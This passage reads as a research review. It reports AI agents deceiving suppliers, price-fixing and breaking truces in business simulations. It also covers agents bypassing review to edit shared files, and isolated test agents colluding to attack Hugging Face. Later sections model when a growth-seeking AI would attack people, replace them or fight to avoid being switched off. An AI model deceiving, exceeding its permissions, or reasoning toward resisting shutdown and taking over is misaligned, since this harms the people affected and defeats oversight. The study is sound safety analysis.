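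Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that the earlier tactics had returned. Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had offered a lower price. It also planned to supply a competitor to lock him into "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". When it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose price-fixing. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

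In July, Claude Opus 5 reached the highest average balance when running a business alone, at $11,182 over five runs. In the Arena, it finished second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol (about $7,400) and ahead of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (about $3,200). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented competing offers to get better prices and broke 11 truces with competitors across all runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. It recognised that price-fixing might be illegal under American law, but later moved towards a similar scheme. TechFeed notes that, shortly before this report, Anthropic had described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models.

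More capable models were therefore not reliably less harmful, even on a task that lasted a simulated year. It is less clear whether the harm helped them earn more. GPT-5.6 Sol broke far fewer truces than Opus 5 and finished slightly ahead of it, but Kimi broke the fewest and finished last. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 also beat Opus 4.7 while using honest tactics. Its source was Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5, though he was citing Andon Labs' results. With so few runs, any of these differences in earnings could be partly luck.

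The simulation also gives agents little reason to look beyond the year, because a supplier who discovers a lie in December can't punish the agent in January, while a real shop would still face that risk.

### When a favour to one agent harms another

Agents can also do harm while trying to help. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces FavorBench, a test in which two agents, Alice and Bob, work on separate tasks in a shared codebase. Each may edit only the files it owns. If Alice needs a change to one of Bob's files, she must ask a reviewer, who approves only changes that harm nobody else. After two tasks, the reviewer stops responding. Bob may still edit his own file, so he could make the change for Alice without a review, which the paper calls a favour.

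Nobody tells Bob to do favours, and he scores points only for his own task. Alice never has anything he needs, so he can't gain a favour in return. Across four models, the agents still did favours on 47 percent of tasks. The rate was about 70 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and about 29 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash in between. For over half of these favours, Alice hadn't asked Bob directly. The agents wrote in a shared channel, and Bob often acted on a request that Alice had addressed to the reviewer.

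A favour can harm other teams that use the same files but take no part in the conversation. Suppose Alice's program needs to fetch 1,000 records at a time, but a setting in Bob's file limits every program to 100. Bob can raise the limit for everyone, which solves Alice's problem but breaks an absent team's program, or he can add a separate limit for Alice's program and leave the others unchanged.

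Half of the tasks had a trap of this kind, always with a safe alternative. On those tasks, 44 percent of favours broke something that an absent team relied on. The rate was between 25 and 75 percent for three of the models, but at most 1.4 percent for Claude. The agents' own tests didn't reveal the damage, so most of this harm probably came from carelessness. Claude's result shows that an agent with the same information could usually avoid it.

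Choudhury and colleagues then changed how many turns Bob had for each task, where a turn is one step of work or communication. They used only GPT-6 Luna for this, with 20 runs of ten tasks in each condition:

| Turns available to the helper | Tasks on which it did a favour |
|---|---|
| 15 | 86% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 4 | 0% |
| 4, with an instruction to help if possible | 87% |

The last row shows that four turns were enough to do a favour. Without the instruction, the agent apparently put its own task first, completing it 98 percent of the time. Choudhury and colleagues describe the agents' conduct as consistent with benevolence. If it was benevolence, it disappeared when time was short and didn't extend to the absent teams.

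Agents did more harm here when they had more time to act. The proportion of favours that were harmful was about the same with eight turns as with fifteen, so halving the number of favours roughly halved the harm. This is a reason to doubt that longer tasks will make agents safer. But the number of turns an agent has is different from how far ahead its goals extend, so the result gives little evidence about the effect of patience.

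Changing the rules had a large effect too. When the researchers told agents to send requests only to the reviewer, Alice obeyed, but Bob still did favours on 61 percent of tasks after reading her messages. When they told agents to edit only what their own task required, the favours stopped. The favours also stopped when the reviewer was always available, and Alice then completed many more of her tasks.

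Two other measures made the favours safer. When every task had a trap, the agents did favours on 77.5 percent of tasks and 44 percent of those favours were harmful, so about 34 percent of tasks ended in harm. A penalty for harm reduced this to about 17 percent, partly because the agents helped less often. Telling them after each task exactly which changes had broken something reduced it to about 18 percent, and they helped more often than before. The effect of this feedback fits the hopeful idea that agents harm others partly because they fail to foresee the consequences, though about half of the harm remained.

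### Harm outside a test

Choudhury and colleagues connect their results with an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI concluded in an August technical report that its agents had probably carried out the attack. METR investigated independently that month and found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to understand how the test would score them.

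These agents were far more capable than the ones that played the public goods games in 2025, and their large-scale cooperation made them more dangerous to an outside company. The test measured hacking ability, so attacking computers was already part of the task, and a single incident can't show how often agents would do this in ordinary work. It does show that an agent can harm someone outside its test without any interest in lasting power, since gaining a better understanding of its own score may be enough of a reason.

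### What these tests can't separate

More capable models differ from older ones in many ways besides capability. Developers train them to refuse certain requests and to sound considerate, and they change this training between versions. A new model may therefore cheat less for reasons unrelated to its greater foresight. Opus 4.8's improvement and Fable 5's relapse came within two weeks of each other, and a change in training seems a more likely cause of the relapse than a decline in planning ability.

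The goals in these tests are also narrow. A human manager who had to maximise one bank balance by the end of December, with no career or conscience to consider, might form a cartel too. Some of the agents' worst conduct may therefore come from following a badly chosen instruction. If so, it is weaker evidence of what the agents want, but it still matters because people who deploy agents often give them such targets.

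An agent may also treat a simulation as a game in which lying is allowed, as it is in poker. No real customer lost a refund in Vending-Bench, and a model that recognises this might treat real customers better. But a model that suspects it is being tested might behave better during the test than afterwards, so recognising a simulation could bias the results in either direction.

None of these studies varies only the goal horizon. Vending-Bench has a long task but a goal that ends with the year. Repeated games measure how a model responds to future rounds, but all the rounds take place in one short conversation. A more direct experiment would give copies of one model the same business for a year, telling some that only this year's balance matters and others that the business will continue for twenty years. If the copies with the longer horizon lied less to suppliers, that would support the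 first claim. If they put more effort into making competitors dependent on them, that would support the worry that long-term goals favour taking power.

### Training on fixed tasks

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers shouldn't expect AI to become more cooperative just because it becomes more capable. Developers mostly train an AI on old data and measure it on fixed tests, which don't react to what it does. The paper calls this approach "solipsistic" because it treats the AI as if it were alone in the world.

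In a standard model of such training, a system in state s takes action a and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The goal of training is to find the *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward, and P stays the same whichever policy the system follows. After release, people, institutions and other AIs adapt to what the system does, so the probabilities depend on its policy π and become P<sub>π</sub>(s′ | s, a). A policy that was best under P may do badly under P<sub>π</sub>.

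One of their examples is competing apps that book restaurant tables. Suppose each app learns to make three bookings for every party and cancel two at the last minute, which gives its users a choice. A restaurant with 60 tables then fills only 20 of them, so it starts accepting 180 bookings. If the apps then stop making extra bookings, 180 parties arrive and 120 of them have nowhere to sit. Every app did what its makers trained it to do, but diners and restaurants were both worse off.

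Trivedi and colleagues say that this kind of optimisation undermines itself, because the more aggressively a system exploits a pattern in people's behaviour, the more reason those people have to change it. They expect the problem to grow with capability, since a more capable system exploits patterns more thoroughly and so provokes larger reactions. Defenders of the second premise could agree with most of this, since it suggests that exploiting others may be short-sighted, but they would expect a capable system to notice that.

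A superintelligence might well notice such responses, since it could read about thousands of earlier products and learn that restaurants respond to false bookings. Trivedi and colleagues describe their extreme case as an AI that can predict everything except the responses to its own release, and their argument relies heavily on this exception. Their case is stronger for present systems, which have limited experience of acting among others who adapt to them.

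Even perfect prediction might not be enough. The folk theorem shows that many different arrangements can last once people have settled into them. Some are much worse than others, and Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process, which may include competition, by which a society reaches the better ones and avoids the worse. An AI that could predict everyone's reactions might steer a society towards whichever arrangement suited the AI best. Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperates with a single partner, but that doesn't answer Trivedi and colleagues' argument, because two sellers who cooperate with each other can still overcharge a whole town.

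Trivedi and colleagues recommend testing AI systems among participants who adapt, designing institutions along with the systems, and making sure that people keep real control over decisions that affect them. Testing among participants who adapt would bring training closer to the conditions in which AI systems will work, but it wouldn't guarantee good conduct. The researchers themselves cite pricing programs that competed against one another and learned to keep prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages.

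## What growth means when it is proposed as a value

An AI that wants only paperclips has a reason to become more intelligent and to gather resources, but it values this growth only for the paperclips it brings. Some writers want growth to be a final goal instead, for people, for societies or for machines. They disagree about what should grow and whose growth counts, and the answers determine how an agent would treat anyone who wasn't contributing to that growth.

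### The growth of patterns

Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, looked for values that could guide the universe after technology had transformed life and mind. He began with the simplest candidate, creating as much happiness as possible. But this might fill the universe with a single unchanging state of bliss, in which thought and humanity had disappeared. To rule that out, he added growth, which he defined as "Increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe".

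A pattern can be almost anything with structure, such as a coral reef or a branch of mathematics. Endless bliss doesn't count as growth, however pleasant it is, because it adds no new patterns. Growth would, however, include a machine producing ever more intricate designs that nobody sees, which is a good reason to value happiness as well.

Goertzel calls this pair of values Joyous Growth, and he admits it isn't friendly to humans. People are far from being as happy as possible, and the same matter and energy might produce more happiness and more patterns if used in some other way. He thinks a universe run on this principle would probably not include the human race.

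He therefore adds choice as a third value. Sentient beings should be free to decide their own futures, even if they choose unhappiness or stagnation. Without this value, an agent could painlessly destroy minds that were unhappy or unproductive and replace them with better ones. An agent that values choice has a reason to help those minds grow instead. Together, the three values make up Voluntary Joyous Growth.

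Choice doesn't give anyone a veto, however. The agent has to weigh the three values against one another, and when two beings want incompatible things, it should side with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth. In the simplest version, it would choose whatever gives the highest total of

V = H + w<sub>G</sub>G + w<sub>C</sub>C,

where H, G and C are the amounts of happiness, growth and choice, and the two weights say how much growth and choice count compared with happiness. Suppose an AI can leave some villagers alone or replace them with new minds. Leaving them alone scores 5 for happiness, 2 for growth and 10 for choice. Replacing them scores 9 for happiness, 8 for growth and nothing for choice, because the villagers don't want to go. If growth has a weight of 1, the AI spares them only if choice has a weight above 1. If the new minds would produce 18 units of growth instead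 of 8, choice needs a weight above 2. How safe the villagers are depends on what the AI could make in their place.

The example also leaves out the choices the new minds would make. If the AI simply wanted as much choice in the universe as possible, those choices might outweigh the villagers'.

Goertzel expects a moderate amount of compassion to follow from his three values, because being good to others is generally an effective way to get them to contribute to joy and growth. This gives his agent a reason for restraint. The agent would also have a kind of concern, since it values happiness for its own sake, but it values total happiness and may not mind whose it is.

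Philip Sutton, who read an early draft, pointed out that the list left out preserving what already exists. Goertzel answered that he saw no intrinsic value in preservation. He hopes the universe is large enough to keep the old patterns people care about and make new ones elsewhere. If every piece of matter ever belonged to a pattern somebody wanted to keep, he would choose growth.

Goertzel also considers a version in which choice comes first, and happiness and growth only settle conflicts. If everyone chose to retire into a private video game forever, unhappy and learning nothing, an agent following this version would have to let them. Goertzel counts that against it, though it would make the villagers much safer.

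His practical advice is more cautious than his principle. He writes that he would never act against his own species, and he suggests making every effort to let people go on living as they do now if they wish, partly because more people would then support the project. He doubts that anyone could guarantee the result.

### Growth without a fixed goal

In 2004, Goertzel wanted to give a machine the right goal and hoped the machine would keep it. In *Superintelligence* (2015), his review of Bostrom's book of the same name, he no longer expects this. He takes up David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's idea of *open-ended intelligence*, a process in which many interacting agents reach higher and higher levels of coordination without any goal set in advance. They see it in evolution, beehives and brain development.

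An open-ended intelligence still has goals, but it revises them, invents new ones and sometimes drops an old one suddenly. Goertzel compares this with how children develop. A boy who wants every toy train in the shop may care mainly about music ten years later. If he had kept his first goal, he would only have become better at collecting toy trains. Goertzel thinks a machine built to keep its original goals forever would be stunted in the same way.

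He also thinks a superintelligence is very unlikely to organise itself around a goal as stupid as making paperclips. This doesn't contradict the orthogonality thesis, which is only about what is possible. Weinbaum goes further and rejects the thesis, because he thinks an agent's abilities and goals shape each other as they develop and can't be separated.

By 2015, Goertzel treats growth less as a quantity to maximise than as a description of what a healthy mind does. This makes it harder to say how an agent guided by growth should treat others. He recommends building AIs that are cooperative from the start, and he would like humans to merge with machines so that humans take part in what comes next. He offers no guarantees, and an agent that can drop any of its goals can drop cooperation too. One of his main examples of open-ended growth is evolution by natural selection, which he calls extremely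 cruel and wasteful by his own human standards. He wants to keep its openness without its cruelty, but his objection to cruelty comes from those standards, not from the idea of growth.

### The growth of people and their knowledge

The American philosopher John Dewey had rejected fixed goals almost a century earlier, though he was thinking of people rather than machines. He held that growth itself is the only moral end. A sick person, for example, needs one particular improvement now and a different one later, so health is never a state that they reach and keep. Dewey saw honesty and justice the same way, as directions in which a person can move. He called people good or bad according to whether they were getting better or worse, regardless of how good or bad they had been.

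Dewey disliked static happiness as much as Goertzel does. He argued that if pleasure is the fixed goal, art, work and even virtue become mere tools for getting it. He thought people find happiness in overcoming obstacles and moving forward.

In his account, growth is an increase in a person's ability to learn from experience and to direct what comes next, so schooling is good if it leaves the pupil better able to go on learning. He needs some way to exclude a burglar's improving technique, but he clearly counts everyone's growth, since he judges any political or economic arrangement by how much it contributes to the all-round growth of every member of society. An agent that accepted this couldn't make up for stunting the villagers by creating cleverer villagers somewhere else.

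The physicist David Deutsch thinks the most important kind of growth is the growth of knowledge. In his view, people make progress by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses, and this can go on without limit because each solution raises new problems. Nobody can predict what people will discover, so nobody knows in advance whose ideas or criticisms will matter. Deutsch therefore gives great moral weight to protecting the means of correcting mistakes. He considers any human or machine that can create explanations to be a person. An agent that valued the growth of knowledge would have a reason to leave people alive and free to disagree with it, at least while it thought they might catch an error it had missed.

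### Economic growth within limits

The economist Tyler Cowen proposes growth as a value for governments and voters. In a summary of his book *Stubborn Attachments* for Cato Unbound (2019), he asks society to hold firmly to sustainable economic growth and absolute human rights. His idea of wealth is broader than GDP, the usual measure of a country's output, because it includes leisure and a sustainable environment.

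Most policies help some people and hurt others, and it is hard to say how much of one person's gain makes up for another's loss. Growth appeals to Cowen because it avoids this problem. He thinks life in a much richer society is better for virtually everyone, as it is in Denmark today compared with 1930. Small differences in the growth rate also add up. With two extra percentage points a year, incomes after about 55 years are three times what they would otherwise be. Cowen thinks people's well-being shouldn't count for less merely because they will live later, though he doesn't object to discounting money.

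He also needs the rights because this long view can make an agent that maximises growth more dangerous. Suppose a country produces 100 units a year and its output grows by 2 percent annually. By enslaving a minority, it could raise growth to 2.1 percent permanently, but this would cause suffering as bad as losing 1,000 units. In the two-hundredth year alone, the country would produce about 1,136 extra units, so an agent that weighed all years equally would accept the suffering. An agent with a yearly discount factor (δ) of 0.95 would value all future extra output at only about 102 units, and would refuse.

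Cowen acknowledges in his book that if people could trade rights against other values, the benefits of growth would outweigh the rights over a long enough period (quoted in Econlib's *Stubborn Detachments*). He therefore makes the rights a limit on how anyone may pursue growth. They are mainly bans on murder, torture and abuse, and he would break them only to prevent something like the end of the world. Schwarz (2019) quotes him as calling them "pretty close to absolute in importance".

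Cowen doesn't say exactly which rights people have. Econlib argues that these rights would rule out bombing cities and keeping out most immigrants, a conclusion he doesn't accept. But he doesn't expect growth and ordinary decency to conflict often, and he told Reason magazine that following common-sense morality more strictly would also help growth.

Cowen values growth for its benefits to humans. He concedes in Cato Unbound that his book gives little guidance about animals, which have been displaced by human expansion and suffered in factory farms. If a machine adopted his principle but counted benefits to its own kind instead, the principle would give it similarly little guidance about how to treat people.

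### The expansion of intelligence

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, is better known as Beff Jezos, according to the podcast Manifold. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) claim that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more usable energy, and that life and intelligence are products of this tendency. In their view, markets continue it by moving resources to the organisations most useful to civilisation. They want to follow this "will of the universe" and speed up the growth of civilisation and intelligence.

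Jezos and bayeslord don't mind whether the intelligence is human. Their movement has no particular loyalty to biological life, and they expect intelligence to need other materials in order to spread to the stars. They mostly advise leaving other agents free to compete and experiment, because they think central control suppresses variety and makes a civilisation worse at adapting. This advice would restrain an agent that wanted to run everything, but it gives the agent no reason to look after anyone who loses the competition.

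Goertzel also argued in 2004 that growth fits the nature of the universe. He even saw some beauty in a species ending itself when its time had come, but because he valued choice, he thought the species would have to agree. A reader of the e/acc notes compares their argument to that of a doctor who leaves a woman's cancer untreated because her body will nourish younger living things.

### Growth in what an agent can affect

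Growth can also mean an increase in what an agent is able to do. Robotics has a precise measure for this, called *empowerment*, which is how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *Empowerment*. They wanted to avoid designing a new goal for every task, so they looked for something useful to almost any creature or machine. Their advice is the title of a companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*.

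As an explanation on Tencent Cloud describes it, empowerment is the most information that an agent could "inject" into its own sensor by acting for n steps. As a formula,

empowerment = max I(A; S′),

where A is a sequence of n actions and S′ is what the agent senses afterwards. I is their *mutual information*, or how much S′ would reveal about which actions the agent had taken. It depends on how often the agent takes each sequence of actions, and "max" means using whichever frequencies make it largest.

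If the effect of every action is certain, this is log<sub>2</sub> of the number of different results the agent can bring about and sense, measured in bits. A robot that can reach any of three rooms, and can tell them apart, has about 1.58 bits. With eight rooms it has 3 bits, and when switched off it has none. Unreliable effects reduce the figure. A switch that always controls a lamp gives 1 bit, but one that leaves the lamp in the wrong state one time in ten gives only about 0.53. If the lamp flickers at random whatever the robot does, the switch gives 0 bits.

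A robot that maximised its own empowerment would therefore avoid being switched off, like Turner and colleagues' patient robot, though it would plan only n steps ahead. It would take people into account only if they affected its options within those steps.

The formula can also use someone else's actions and senses, which changes the robot's behavior a great deal. Suppose a house has eight rooms and one key, and Maria can't leave her room without it. If the robot keeps the key, it has 3 bits of empowerment and she has none. A robot that maximizes its own empowerment has no reason to give up the key. A robot that maximizes Maria's empowerment treats its own abilities only as a means of increasing hers, so it gives her the key and also tries to keep her alive and well, because she can't affect anything if she is dead.

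This is still different from caring about what Maria wants. She may be happiest in the room with the piano and have no use for the other seven. She may want to sell the house and enter a convent, which would close off many options, and a robot devoted to her empowerment would have a reason to stop her. Goertzel's third value would count in favour of letting her go. A robot that considers only Maria could also increase her empowerment by giving her the keys to her neighbours' houses.

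### Why growth appeals to agents that change themselves

A machine that can rewrite its own program may come to understand the world differently from the people who built it. This is a problem for designers who give it a fixed goal, because the machine may finish the goal, or the goal may turn out to be a mistake. An agent told to fill a library has nothing left to do once the shelves are full, and one told to teach the physics of 1900 would soon be teaching errors. A goal like "learn more physics" still makes sense after every discovery, even one showing that most of the old physics was wrong.

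Goertzel adds that abstract principles are more likely to survive repeated rewriting. He thinks a rule such as "Don't kill humans" is too specific to last, while something as general as Voluntary Joyous Growth might last. Such a principle may be an *attractor*, a pattern that a changing system tends to settle into from many starting points. Engineers could also build it into a machine's working parts, for example by rewarding the concept-forming process whenever it produces a concept that contains a lot of new pattern.

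Small differences in durability would matter over many rewrites. A rule with a 5 percent chance of being lost in each rewrite would have about an 8 percent chance of lasting through 50 of them, compared with about 78 percent if the chance of loss were 0.5 percent. But Goertzel offered the link between abstraction and durability as an intuition to be tested on simple self-modifying machines. Bostrom also expects agents to protect their final goals, however specific those goals are.

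A durable value can still be a bad one. Goertzel himself says that a lust for power would probably survive too, because it is as simple and abstract as growth. Growth may also keep its name while its meaning changes. A machine could begin by increasing people's knowledge and end by increasing its own hardware, and both would count as growth.

Özkural (2014), in *Godseed*, considered a list of general goals that don't centre on humans, several of them forms of growth, such as maximising intelligence, energy production, control or capital. He thinks predictions of AI catastrophe are far-fetched, but even he concluded that goals which look benevolent can carry significant risk. He suggests adding a general constraint, such as a rule against interfering with others, or giving the machine less autonomy. Some of the other proposals also set a limit on growth:

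| Version | What grows | Whose growth counts | Separate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary Joyous Growth | Patterns, alongside happiness | The whole universe's | Choice, weighed against the other two |
| Open-ended intelligence | Intelligence that revises its own goals | Networks of people and machines | None, though Goertzel hopes for cooperative designs |
| Dewey's moral growth | The ability to learn and direct experience | Every member of society's | None |
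| Deutsch's growth of knowledge | Explanations | Anyone's who can create them | Protecting the means of correcting mistakes |
| Cowen's growth plus rights | Wealth, broadly measured | Present and future humans' | Nearly absolute human rights |
| Effective accelerationism | Civilisation and intelligence | Any intelligence's, biological or not | None |
| Own empowerment | Influence over later sensations | The agent's | None |
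| Another's empowerment | Influence over later sensations | The chosen person's | None |

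## Whether valuing growth would restrain an agent

Most versions of growth as a value include no separate limit on growth, so an agent guided by one of them would avoid harming others only if doing so slowed its own growth. Harming others could slow it, because growth compounds. An agent that loses almost everything in a failed war has to start again from very little, and one that loses everything can't grow at all.

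### Avoiding ruin

Suppose peace multiplies an agent's resources by 1.8 every decade. Attacking its neighbours instead would triple its resources if it won but leave it with only 1 percent of them if it lost. With a 90 percent chance of winning, an attack would multiply its resources by about 2.7 on average. An agent that wanted the highest average would therefore attack, as it would at any chance of winning above about 60 percent.

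The average is misleading for an agent that makes this choice many times. Nine wins and one loss multiply its resources by 3<sup>9</sup> × 0.01, or about 197, while ten decades of peace multiply them by 1.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 357. Attacking has the higher average only because of the unlikely runs in which the agent never loses.

In 1956, John Kelly worked out how to get the fastest long-run growth from repeated gambles. His rule, the *Kelly criterion*, is to choose whatever gives the highest expected logarithm of one's resources. *The Kelly Criterion*, an online essay, quotes his reason, which is that logarithms add up over repeated bets, so that over a long series their average determines the result. If the chance of winning is p, an attack has an expected logarithm of

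p ln 3 + (1 − p) ln 0.01,

compared with ln 1.8, or 0.59, for peace. At a 90 percent chance of winning, the attack scores 0.53 and the agent declines. At 95 percent it scores 0.81 and the agent attacks. The switch comes at about 91 percent.

An agent that wants the fastest long-run growth is thus much more cautious than one that wants the highest average. But its caution depends on how badly a failed attack would hurt it:

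| Share of resources left after losing | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 58% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 95% |

The agent's fear of ruin protects others only while they are dangerous to it. Neighbours who could ruin the agent are fairly safe, but villagers who could do it only a little damage are not, since a strong agent would usually have more than a 58 percent chance of beating them.

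If losing left the agent with nothing, the logarithm would be minus infinity, and the agent would refuse to attack unless it was certain to win. But peace may also carry a risk of total ruin, if people can switch the agent off for good. Suppose this risk is 1 percent a decade, and a single war, which the agent has a 5 percent chance of losing, would end the danger permanently. The agent then has a 61 percent chance of lasting 50 decades if it keeps the peace and 95 percent if it goes to war, so an agent that wanted above all to avoid ruin would attack.

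An agent that values growth might also prefer many small wars to one large one. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) gives Kelly's rule for a simple bet, which is to stake a share of your wealth equal to your average profit per unit staked, divided by the odds. Suppose that an agent has a 60 percent chance of doubling whatever it commits to a raid and otherwise loses it. Anything it holds back keeps its value. Its average profit is 0.2 per unit and the odds are 1 to 1, so it commits a fifth of its resources each time and grows by about 2 percent a raid. It would join every raid that was profitable on average, without ever staking everything it has.

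Even for a gambler, the rule is quite risky. Ziemba describes a simulation in which a gambler starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14 percent. Over 1,000 runs, a gambler who followed the rule finished with more than $100,000 in 166 runs, failed to come out ahead in 130, and had $18 left in the worst run. A gambler who staked half as much finished with more than $100,000 in only one run, but failed to come out ahead in just 46. People living beside a growing agent would probably prefer it to grow more slowly.

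The economist Paul Samuelson objected that Kelly's rule is best only for someone who values wealth by its logarithm, and Ziemba agrees. *Why Bet Kelly?*, a forum essay, similarly argues that getting the highest growth rate is no reason to follow the rule, unless you are in a contest where the highest growth rate wins. An agent that "values growth" might want the fastest long-run rate or the largest expected amount, and in the second case it attacks at 60 percent.

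An agent can also be cautious without valuing growth. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to prefer, for example, a guaranteed $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. If such an AI turned out to have bad goals, people could pay it not to rebel, because it would prefer a modest but likely payment to a gamble on taking over. *Risk-Averse AIs* adds that an AI trained this way could have almost any final goal, including making paperclips.

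An agent that followed Kelly's rule would be less cautious than this once it had some money. With $80, it is indifferent between the two options, because 80 × 180 equals 120 × 120, and with more than that it takes the gamble. Its caution about any fixed sum fades as its wealth grows, though it still avoids gambles that could cost it nearly everything.

Training an AI to be cautious may also be difficult. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) see caution as a possible failsafe. But developers could afford to train it only on small gambles, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the caution would have to carry over to astronomically large ones. In the comments on *Risk-Averse AIs*, one of its writers is unsure whether anyone can make a superintelligence reliably cautious, but thinks the chances are good enough to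 try. A cautious AI might also wait until a rebellion was more likely to succeed.

### Sharing good and bad luck

Valuing growth can give an agent a reason to help others as well as a reason not to fight them. Peters and Adamou (2015) argue in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation* that pooling resources raises long-run growth because it evens out good and bad luck. Suppose that each of two villages has an equal chance every year of doubling its wealth or halving it. Alone, neither grows in the long run, because each halving cancels a doubling. If their luck is independent and they pool their wealth every year and split it equally, the village that had the better year gives some of its wealth to the other, but both grow by about 12 percent a year in the long run.

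This is a good argument for cooperation between equals. When the parties differ, cooperation may not be worthwhile. *Evolution of cooperation in networked heterogeneous fluctuating environments* (2019) concludes that the success of cooperation then depends on the parties' individual traits and on who is connected to whom. For example, an AI's wealth might grow steadily by 20 percent a year. Pooling it with one of the villages would reduce that growth to about 17 percent, so the AI would refuse.

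An AI with good and bad years of its own might gain from pooling with the village. But it could get much the same benefit without keeping the farmers, by taking their fields and farming them itself, because having different fields evens out its luck.

### Other minds as sources of novelty

An agent that wants new knowledge or new patterns has a reason to spare people even if they can't harm it. Each person has a particular history and point of view, so people think and do things that the agent couldn't have predicted. Killing them would permanently end this source of unpredictable ideas and actions. Controlling them closely or making them all alike would reduce it, so the agent also has a reason to leave them free.

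This argument works even if people are no better than machines at anything, as long as they are different. It also gives an uncertain agent a reason to wait. Suppose the agent could gain 5 by using a village's land, but there is a 1 percent chance that the villagers will one day produce something worth 1,000 that it couldn't get any other way. Destroying them would gain the agent 5 but lose it 10 on average, so it spares them. As Turchin pointed out, it can still reverse that decision later.

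But the agent would then value people for what they produce. It would not object to an artist's misery if the paintings were original, and it would have no reason to keep people who had run out of ideas. It might even start a famine to see how people responded.

The agent may not need many people to supply it with ideas. If each person has a 1 percent chance of thinking of a particular idea, there is a 99.3 percent chance that at least one of 500 people will think of it, and another 500 people would add less than one percentage point. Large populations matter more for rare ideas. If only one person in a billion would think of something, a billion people have a 63 percent chance of finding it, and eight billion are almost certain to. The number of people the agent would keep therefore depends on how much it wants the rarest ideas and what it could do with everyone else's land.

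An agent that values growth may also find ways to get more novelty from the same resources. Suppose a village produces 10 new ideas a year, while computers running simulated people or newly designed minds on the same land would produce 1,000. An agent that valued only the number of ideas would replace the village with the computers.

The best reply is that minds designed by the agent might share its blind spots, so people could keep producing ideas that those minds never would. That is plausible for early systems, whose copies might all think alike. But a more capable agent could deliberately design minds unlike its own, or copy the villagers and give each copy a different life. It would then have little reason to keep the original villagers, unless it thought the copies lacked something.

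Defenders of this argument can add a rule that the agent must never dominate, deceive or discard anyone, however much it would gain. This would protect people far better, even those in a village where nobody had had a new idea for a century, but the protection would come from the rule rather than from valuing novelty.

### Dewey's burglar

In *Experience & Education*, Dewey also considers what kind of growth is good. He takes up the objection that a burglar can grow too, from a beginner into an expert. He accepts this, but asks whether such growth "promotes or retards growth in general". He describes a spoilt child who learns to expect others to satisfy his whims, and so becomes worse at anything that takes effort. Dewey leaves readers to decide about the burglar, but seems to expect them to say that burglary closes off other kinds of growth.

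Emerson and Ayim disagree about this answer in *Dewey and Peirce on Curriculum and the Three R's* (1980). Ayim argues that a burglar could advance from petty theft to armed robbery, study the tax system to cheat it, and set up a company of thieves with pensions and adult education. Ayim adds that stealing might leave the burglar more time for philosophy.

Ayim also points out that every kind of growth takes time from some other kind. Someone who studies all day will not become a good pickpocket, so study limits growth too. Ayim therefore thinks that Dewey has to say which kinds of growth are good, and that he can't do so by appealing only to more growth.

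Emerson replies that burglars succeed only because most people are trusting and responsible. This is true, and a society of burglars would fail, but it doesn't show that a single burglar in an honest society will stop growing. A powerful AI wouldn't even need anyone's trust to take a valley, and the valley's resources might help it grow in every direction. If Dewey's test covers only the agent's own growth, taking the valley passes the test.

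Ayim prefers the view of the philosopher Charles Peirce, who thought that people should seek the truth together and regarded each person's growth as only one cell in a larger organism. This view would condemn a burglar who lived off the community, but it gives individuals less reassurance, because an organism can replace its cells. Peirce held that it is illogical to refuse to sacrifice your own soul to save the whole world, and an agent might apply the same reasoning to other people's souls.

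Other philosophers have tried to defend Dewey without giving growth a fixed end. Ralston's *A More Practical Pedagogical Ideal* reports Richard Rorty's view that it is a mistake to ask for a criterion of growth, because a criterion would shrink the future to fit the present. Hildreth's *What Good is Growth?* (2011) instead finds criteria in Dewey that citizens can use to judge their own schools and institutions. Both answers are reasonable for human teachers and citizens, who usually care about children already and can object when a school fails them. An AI guided only by growth wouldn't have that concern, and Hildreth's answer helps the villagers only if they have a say in the judgement.

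Dewey's case for treating people well doesn't rest on growth alone. He asks why we prefer democratic and humane arrangements to harsh ones, and the only good reason he can find is that they give more people a better quality of experience. This reason can restrain only an agent that already cares about people's experience.

### Counting everyone's growth

Even if an agent values other people's growth as well as its own, it still has to decide how to divide limited resources. Suppose an AI and 1,000 villagers share a fixed supply of energy, and the AI can turn each unit into three times as much growth as a villager can. If the AI maximises total growth, it keeps all the energy for itself, even though it values the villagers' growth as much as its own.

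The AI could instead maximise the sum of the logarithms of each party's growth. Leaving anyone with almost nothing would greatly reduce this sum. The rule leads to equal shares, because tripling one party's growth adds the same amount, ln 3, however the energy is divided. The villagers would then together get 99.9 percent of the energy.

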